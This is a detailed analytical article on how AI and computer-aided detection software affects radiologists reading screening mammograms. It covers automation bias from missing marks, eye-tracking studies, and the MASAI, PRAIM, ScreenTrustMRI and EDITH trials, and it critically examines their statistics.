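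Both studies relied largely on film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with a tool to 129,807 read without one. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the tool and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

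Radiologists who had worked both with and without a tool were less likely to detect a cancer when they used it. Their odds of detecting one were 0.53 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist who detects 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean a fall to about 78%, although the interval is compatible with anything from 67% to almost no change.

None of these studies assigned the tool at random, so differences between clinics or patients may explain part of the results. A randomised English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, had results more favourable to the tools. One reader with a tool detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without one detected 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). One reader could hardly have done as well as two if the tool generally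 made readers worse.

American clinics had spent years paying for software that did not help on average, so radiologists who worked through that period had good reason to doubt the next product.

### Cancers that the tool left unmarked

If a tool has no effect on average, readers may be ignoring it, or its gains on some cancers may offset its losses on others. A British trial of an older tool, R2 ImageChecker, allowed researchers to check. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool and once without. On average it changed neither sensitivity nor specificity. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues separated the cancers that the tool had marked correctly from those it had missed:

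| | Readers' miss rate when the tool succeeded | Readers' miss rate when the tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without the tool | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Reading with the tool | 12.4% | 59.4% |

Readers did far worse on the cancers the tool missed than on those it caught, even when they had not seen its output. Most of the gap therefore comes from images that are hard for both people and software. When readers used the tool, the gap grew from 43 to 47 percentage points, a small change that could be chance.

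The pattern is clearer in the cases where readers changed their decision between the two readings. When the tool had marked the cancer correctly, 147 decisions were better with it and 113 were worse. When it had missed the cancer, 73 were better and 89 were worse. A difference this large would be unusual if readers had ignored the output (p = 0.03). The absence of marks also helped readers with healthy women's images, where false alarms on unmarked images fell from 15.5% of decisions to 9.7%.

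The trial contained few unmarked cancers, so the team ran two more experiments. In the first, described by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 20 readers from the trial judged 60 new cases with the tool. It had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking only the wrong places or by leaving the images unmarked. The readers' sensitivity was so low that the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool, to find out whether the cancers were simply too hard to see. Without the six cancers that were probably occult, the results were:

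| Tool's output | Cancers | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| No marks | 5 | 33% | 54% |

Missing marks may not explain the whole 21-point gap in the last row. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and readers with the tool also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped them. If that 9-point deficit comes from a difference between the groups, the missing marks account for about 12 of the 21 points. Qualifications don't seem to explain the deficit, because the group with the tool included more radiologists. Both the 21-point and 12-point estimates are imprecise because there were only five unmarked cancers.

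Some readers did not realise how often the tool was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The team considered two explanations. Readers might stop searching too soon, or they might notice a doubtful area and take the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. Observers who sat with readers saw some of them treat a missing mark this way, but the team found no direct evidence of a shorter search. The observers also heard one reader say of a marked area that without the mark "I'd probably let it go". The tool's makers designed it to help readers notice things, but readers also used it to decide what those things were.

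### Gains for weaker readers and losses for stronger ones

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the 50 readers and 180 cases. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They measured a reader's ability, also without the tool, as:

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

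A reader who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability to estimate the chance that a reader would recall a given cancer with and without the tool, and took the difference as the tool's effect.

The tool raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the sensitivity of the six strongest readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The tool had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones.

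The loss among strong readers is less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, and they picked the six readers by their scores without the tool. Those six had found 40% of the harder cancers unaided, compared with 29% for everyone else. If their lead was partly luck, they would have done worse in another reading even without the tool. If it was all luck, it would explain about 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because the correlation between ability and sensitivity was not significant, but it was close (p = 0.08). They also found no significant effect when they analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, so missing marks may not have caused the loss.

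A missing mark is weak evidence about a faint sign because the tool misses most of the harder cancers. Suppose a reader gives an area a 20% chance of being cancer, and the tool leaves 80% of harmless areas like it unmarked. If the cancer would be an easy one, which the tool fails to mark 18% of the time, a missing mark lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would be a hard one, which the tool fails to mark 73% of the time, the chance falls only to about 19%. A reader who knows only that the tool misses a quarter of all cancers would lower the chance to 7% in both cases, which is far too low for the hard one.

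### Newer software and where readers look

Modern tools miss fewer cancers, so readers have better reason to rely on them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without software and again at least six weeks later with Lunit's tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The cases included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked.

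The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it. With the software, they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on those images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. On the wrongly marked images, each fixation was slightly shorter with the software (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but specificity improved from 21% to 39%. Taib told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers searched less hard when the software failed to mark the right area.

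The change in gaze amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they were harmless, as the British observers had seen years earlier. It would help to know how long each reader looked at the cancer itself.

Another problem is that everyone read without the software first. When they read again with it, they recalled fewer of the cancers it had missed, but also fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, and a group that read the images twice without the software would have shown whether this happens without it. The software's low scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks that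 scored no more than 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the software, and two did with it.

Experiments on other tasks also show that wrong output can mislead readers. Researchers in Rhode Island asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first unaided and then with invented AI results. Unaided, the five radiologists in the analysis missed four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the supposed AI called these images normal, they missed the cancers between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than beginners. This seems to conflict with the British finding that the strongest readers lost most, although years of experience and ability are different measures.

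Correct marks also change how radiologists search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using the software looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the software has marked the cancer, but it risks missing a cancer the software didn't mark.

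These experiments measure how susceptible readers are to wrong output, not how often it harms patients. The researchers chose cases so that the software had missed 35% of the cancers in the eye-tracking set and the older tool had missed two-thirds of those in the 2004 set. Software misses a smaller share of cancers in ordinary screening, which makes the harm rarer. But cancer is much rarer there, and Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more when disease is less common. A missing mark might therefore reassure a screening reader more than it does a volunteer who expects half the images to contain cancer.

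### Can a different display help?

Hospitals could ask readers to judge the image before they see any marks. In laboratory studies, untrained volunteers missed fewer targets when marks appeared after their first search than when the marks were there from the start. But the British trial told readers to look at the films first, and some still used the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall. A stricter version would record the reader's first decision and not allow the absence of a mark to cancel a recall.

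Another design shows the software's findings only when the reader asks about a particular spot. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation of this kind. An unmarked image is then no evidence that the software found nothing, because every image starts unmarked. However, the software cannot alert the reader to a cancer they never suspected, and a query about a doubtful spot that returns no finding may be even more reassuring than a missing mark.

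In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists missed 33.0% of the wrongly cleared cancers when the supposed AI gave only a verdict of normal or abnormal, and 20.7% when it also drew a box around suspicious areas. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images left readers with more attention for the cancers the AI had missed, which had no box. But the figures come from about 20 readings in each session, so the difference is only two or three misses, and the session with boxes always came last. In the eye-tracking study, sensitivity still fell sharply even though Lunit's software also outlines suspicious areas.

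A more promising idea is to show how reliable each result is. At the RSNA meeting that ended on December 3, 2026, Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a system that sorts the software's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard software and 61.7% without any. The system addresses the problem with faint signs because readers can tell whether an image was a reliable negative or an uncertain case.

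The results need confirmation in larger studies, as Bahl acknowledged. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called normal came from women with cancer, so the test was very different from ordinary screening. Specificity and the overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether readers became better at judging images or just more willing to recall patients. When the software is wrong with high confidence, the label "reliable" could also strengthen the false reassurance.

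Warnings and explanations have had mixed results. In a British experiment with untrained volunteers, a mild warning that marks could mislead made no difference. A strong warning reduced both misses and false alarms when half the images contained a target, but only false alarms when a tenth did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with biased AI and 63.9% when it also explained its predictions, a difference that was not significant.

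Developers could lower the threshold so that fewer cancers go unmarked. Taib and colleagues favour this because their readers coped well with false marks. However, it would slow reading, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Alberdi and colleagues proposed that hospitals occasionally mix in test cases with wrong output, to remind readers what the tool can miss. This would train readers not to take the tool's silence as reassurance, but it would add work, and nobody seems to have tested it in screening.

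### Which kind of distrust helps

Distrust of marks and distrust of missing marks have opposite effects. In the invented screening programme, the software flagged 8 of the reader's 20 misses, and the reader found 8 cancers that the software did not flag. Suppose that reassurance makes the reader miss half of those last 8, roughly the drop in the eye-tracking study. The table shows how many of the 100 cancers the reader then misses:

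| | Not reassured by missing marks | Reassured by missing marks |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every correct mark | 12 | 16 |
| Acts on half of the marks on cancers they would have missed | 16 | 20 |
| Acts on none of those marks | 20 | 24 |

A reader who acts on half of those marks but is reassured when there are none does no better than a reader without software, which would resemble the American results. A reader who dismisses the marks but is still reassured when there are none does worse than one without software.

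The best reader in the table takes a mark as a reason to look again but doesn't let a missing mark overrule their own suspicion. They will probably recall more healthy women than a reader who finds missing marks reassuring, but their judgement of unmarked images stays independent. This matters most where the software has replaced the second human reader and nobody else will look at the images.

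## Swedish and German screening: does adding software leave fewer cancers unfound?

In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång's team randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard double reading or to screening with the Transpara software. In the software group, Transpara replaced the second human reader except for examinations with its top score of 10, which still had two. A radiologist reading alone could therefore be reassured by a low score and miss a cancer, with no second reader to catch it. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

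The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years of follow-up had given missed cancers time to emerge. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported these figures for interval cancers and accuracy:

| | With software | Standard double reading |
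|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set beforehand, here 20%. The interval cancer rate with software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 18% is inside the margin, the trial showed that the plan was not much worse than double reading. It did not show that the plan prevented more interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

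Sensitivity improved by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.031), and false alarms hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with software and 2.0% without it, and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

### Seven extra cancers found for each interval cancer avoided

Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 under double reading, an increase of 1.4 per 1,000 (29%). Interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Even a 35% fall, the largest in the confidence interval, would be about 0.6 per 1,000, less than half of the extra detections.

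Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers. Radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with software and 262 without it, calculated from the published rates. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 known cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. Chance would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time, so most of the gap probably has another explanation.

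The gap also affects how to interpret the improvement in sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so every extra detection raises it, even if the cancer would never have done harm. If the software group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

Double reading would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening. The researchers can test this by following both groups through another round. If the software only found cancers earlier, radiologists should then find more cancers in the women who first had double reading, and the gap should shrink. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says her team plans to study the next round.

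Other extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so treating them harms her without any benefit. Ductal carcinoma in situ is the main concern, because much of it may never spread beyond the milk ducts.

Allegretto reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancer was about the same in the two groups, 90.7% with software and 91.8% without. But in-situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so few appear as interval cancers, and sensitivity will be high however many the radiologists find. There were 7 in-situ interval cancers with software and 4 without. These counts and percentages imply that radiologists found about 68 in-situ cancers with software and 45 without, so in-situ cancers make up about 23 of the 76 extra detections.

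The other 53 or so were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that finding the extra cancers is a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of them but doesn't rule it out, because a small invasive cancer that hasn't spread could be a dangerous one that radiologists caught early or a slow one that would never have caused harm.

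The next screening round cannot fully show whether the extra cancers found with software were harmful ones found earlier or harmless ones. Ordinary double reading may also find a harmless cancer two years later, once it has grown a little, and this would look the same as if software had found a harmful cancer earlier. If the women who had double reading are screened with software next time, the number of cancers found among them will catch up even faster, whether those cancers are harmful or harmless. This could happen, since Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the software. Fewer advanced cancers over the following years would be a better sign of benefit, and Lång's team also intends to measure this.

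Neither explanation accounts for the 82 interval cancers that appeared despite the software. Some were probably missed by both the software and the radiologists, some may have been flagged by the software and dismissed by a radiologist, and others were not yet visible. Researchers can distinguish these cases quite well because the trial's images and scores are on file. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect, and is running the same software on the double-reading group's images.

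A much larger fall in interval cancers was unlikely, because in the Norwegian and Swedish reruns the software correctly marked even a faint sign in fewer than one in five of them. Newer software may not change this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a later version of Transpara gave its top score to more of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had detected (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

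### The German alert

MASAI measured the whole screening plan, so its results don't show which cancers a radiologist found because of the software. PRAIM, a German study of routine screening published in 2025, recorded this directly. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women and chose for each examination whether to use software from Vara. At least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women.

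The software labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone read them. For the most suspicious ones, it could show an alert, called the safety net, but only after a radiologist had read the image without marks and judged it unsuspicious.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that 3,959 examinations, or 1.5%, scored high enough for an alert. In 1,726 of them, the radiologist had already judged the image suspicious and no alert appeared. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts that did appear, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses (142 invasive, 61 in situ and one of another kind).

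Radiologists also corrected the software. They sent 8,032 of the examinations it had labelled normal to the consensus meeting, and 20 of those women had cancer:

| | Software disagreed with a radiologist's "normal" | Radiologist disagreed with the software's "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 alerts | 8,032 sent to the meeting |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
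| Cancers per 100 women recalled | 38 | 1 |

The software corrected far more of the radiologists' misses than they corrected of its own, and with far fewer recalls. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. According to the paper, the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alert, but two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second may have flagged some of them anyway. The radiologists could correct the software's misses only when they could see the cancer themselves, in images they already knew the software had labelled normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those images, compared with 30 seconds on images with neither a label nor an alert.

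The software's "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among women screened without the software's help, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software would have labelled normal. Radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the same rate. The difference is borderline statistically significant.

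The figures only partly fit automation bias, an obvious possible explanation. Radiologists who used the software sent 5.2% of these examinations to the meeting, almost the same share as those who did not (5.1%), and recalled slightly more of the women. Doctors took fewer biopsies after recall in the software group, so if the label reassured anyone, it may have been those doing the follow-up tests. The two groups of examinations may also have differed from the start.

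Differences between the groups are the main weakness of the study. Some radiologists preferred to use Vara's viewer for examinations the software had labelled normal, then switch to their usual program for the rest. This left the software group with fewer suspicious images. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without it. After adjusting for who read each examination and how the software had labelled it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment is reasonable, and several checks supported it, but it accounts for more than half of the adjusted difference. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara.

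In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, a larger share than the Swedish figures imply. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be chance. Radiologists using the software found fewer high-grade invasive cancers, 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8 without it. The software could not have reduced the number of aggressive cancers women had, so the difference must reflect chance, remaining differences between the groups, or some cancers that radiologists missed when using it.

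PRAIM cannot yet show whether fewer women developed interval cancers, because it required only 200 days of follow-up. The researchers planned to look again after two to three years. They also want to know what happened to the women whose mammograms triggered the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. If many of them later had cancer in the marked place, radiologists could have found more cancers by acting on the alerts.

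### Does software add little as a second reader?

Both studies contradict the claim that the software "adds little", if that means it finds few cancers beyond those a radiologist finds. In Sweden, radiologists found more cancers with the software than under standard double reading, even though only one of them read most of the software-assisted examinations. In Germany, alerts that radiologists accepted led to 0.8 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, all from images that a trained reader had first called normal. The older American tools had produced no such increase.

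The claim is more plausible if it means that about as many cancers still appear between screenings. A fall of 0.21 per 1,000 would mean about five fewer interval cancers a year in a department that screens 25,000 women, and the true number could be zero. Clinicians who complain about shared misses are right that most interval cancers remain. But the Swedish plan also removed one human reading from most examinations, so it may have missed some cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. MASAI therefore does not show how many interval cancers the software would prevent if hospitals added it and kept both readers.

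### A different image for cancers that mammograms hide

A third reading of the same mammogram can't find a cancer that the image doesn't show. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) doesn't use X-rays, and doctors usually inject a contrast agent that collects in tumours because their blood vessels tend to be leaky. A cancer can therefore stand out on MRI even when dense tissue hides it on a mammogram. If MRI missed 10% of these hidden cancers, the undetected share would fall from 100% to 10%.

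MRI is too expensive and trained staff are too scarce to offer it to every screened woman. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used software called AISmartDensity to choose who should have one. According to AuntMinnie, the software's score combines the woman's underlying risk, the chance that her tissue is masking a cancer, and any suspicious signs. The score can therefore be high even when the software can't detect her cancer. In the Norwegian reviews, radiologists would have had good reason to dismiss many correct marks because the marked tissue looked normal. ScreenTrustMRI avoids this problem because radiologists don't need to find anything at the marked spot for the score to lead to another test.

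Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that researchers ran the tool on the mammograms of 59,810 women who had received a normal result. It rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk, and 1,315 of those joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was offered MRI and the other continued with ordinary screening.

The main outcome was late detection within 27 months. It covered interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. This is a better test than counting the cancers MRI finds, because detecting a harmless cancer does not improve the result.

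*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2026) reports late detection in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, or one late detection avoided for about every 47 women in the MRI group. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000. That is nearly a hundred times the fall in MASAI, but MASAI included everyone who came for screening, while this trial included only a small high-risk group.

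With about 650 women in each group, these rates correspond to only 17 or 18 late detections without MRI and 3 with it. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, and even 40% would be a large effect.

Neither Gudmundsson nor Hall reports how many women had further tests or a biopsy because of a harmless finding on MRI. A screening programme would need that number to decide whether avoiding one late detection per 47 women is worth the false alarms. The researchers also want a study of costs and longer follow-up to see whether fewer women die. Regulators have not approved the tool for clinical use.

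Every woman in the randomised part had a high score, so the trial tested MRI directly but tested the software's choice of women only indirectly. Two comparisons suggest that the choice was good. Cancer was found late in just under 3 per 1,000 women whom the software rated low-risk, about a ninth of the rate in high-risk women without MRI. In DENSE, an earlier trial that selected women by breast density alone, MRI reduced interval cancers by only 4.1 per 1,000. The two trials enrolled different women, so the second comparison is less reliable.

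Even good selection of women for MRI would leave many missed cancers unfound. If the rates in the trial applied to all 59,810 women, there would be about 119 late detections among the high-risk women and up to 166 among the rest. Offering MRI to all 4,555 high-risk women might prevent about 97 of these 285, or roughly a third. More than half of the 285 would still occur in women whose mammograms neither the radiologists nor the software had flagged. These figures are only a guide, because the women who volunteered may differ from those who did not.

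### The British trial

EDITH, the British trial, has no results yet. Recruitment had just begun when The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) appeared on December 4. Cambridgeshire is the first area to take part. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a budget of £10 million and a plan to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Zhang reports that the health service will change its screening only if the evidence shows that reading with software is as safe and effective as current practice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

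The trial's size should help with the question MASAI left open. If a third of the planned 660,000 women have standard double reading, and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, that group will have nearly 390, compared with 93 in the same group in MASAI. If software again reduced the rate by 12%, the confidence interval would run from about a 24% reduction to a 2% increase. British women also wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers will have time to appear, which should narrow the interval further. But if recruitment takes three years, this wait means the last women will not reach their next screening until about the end of 2032.
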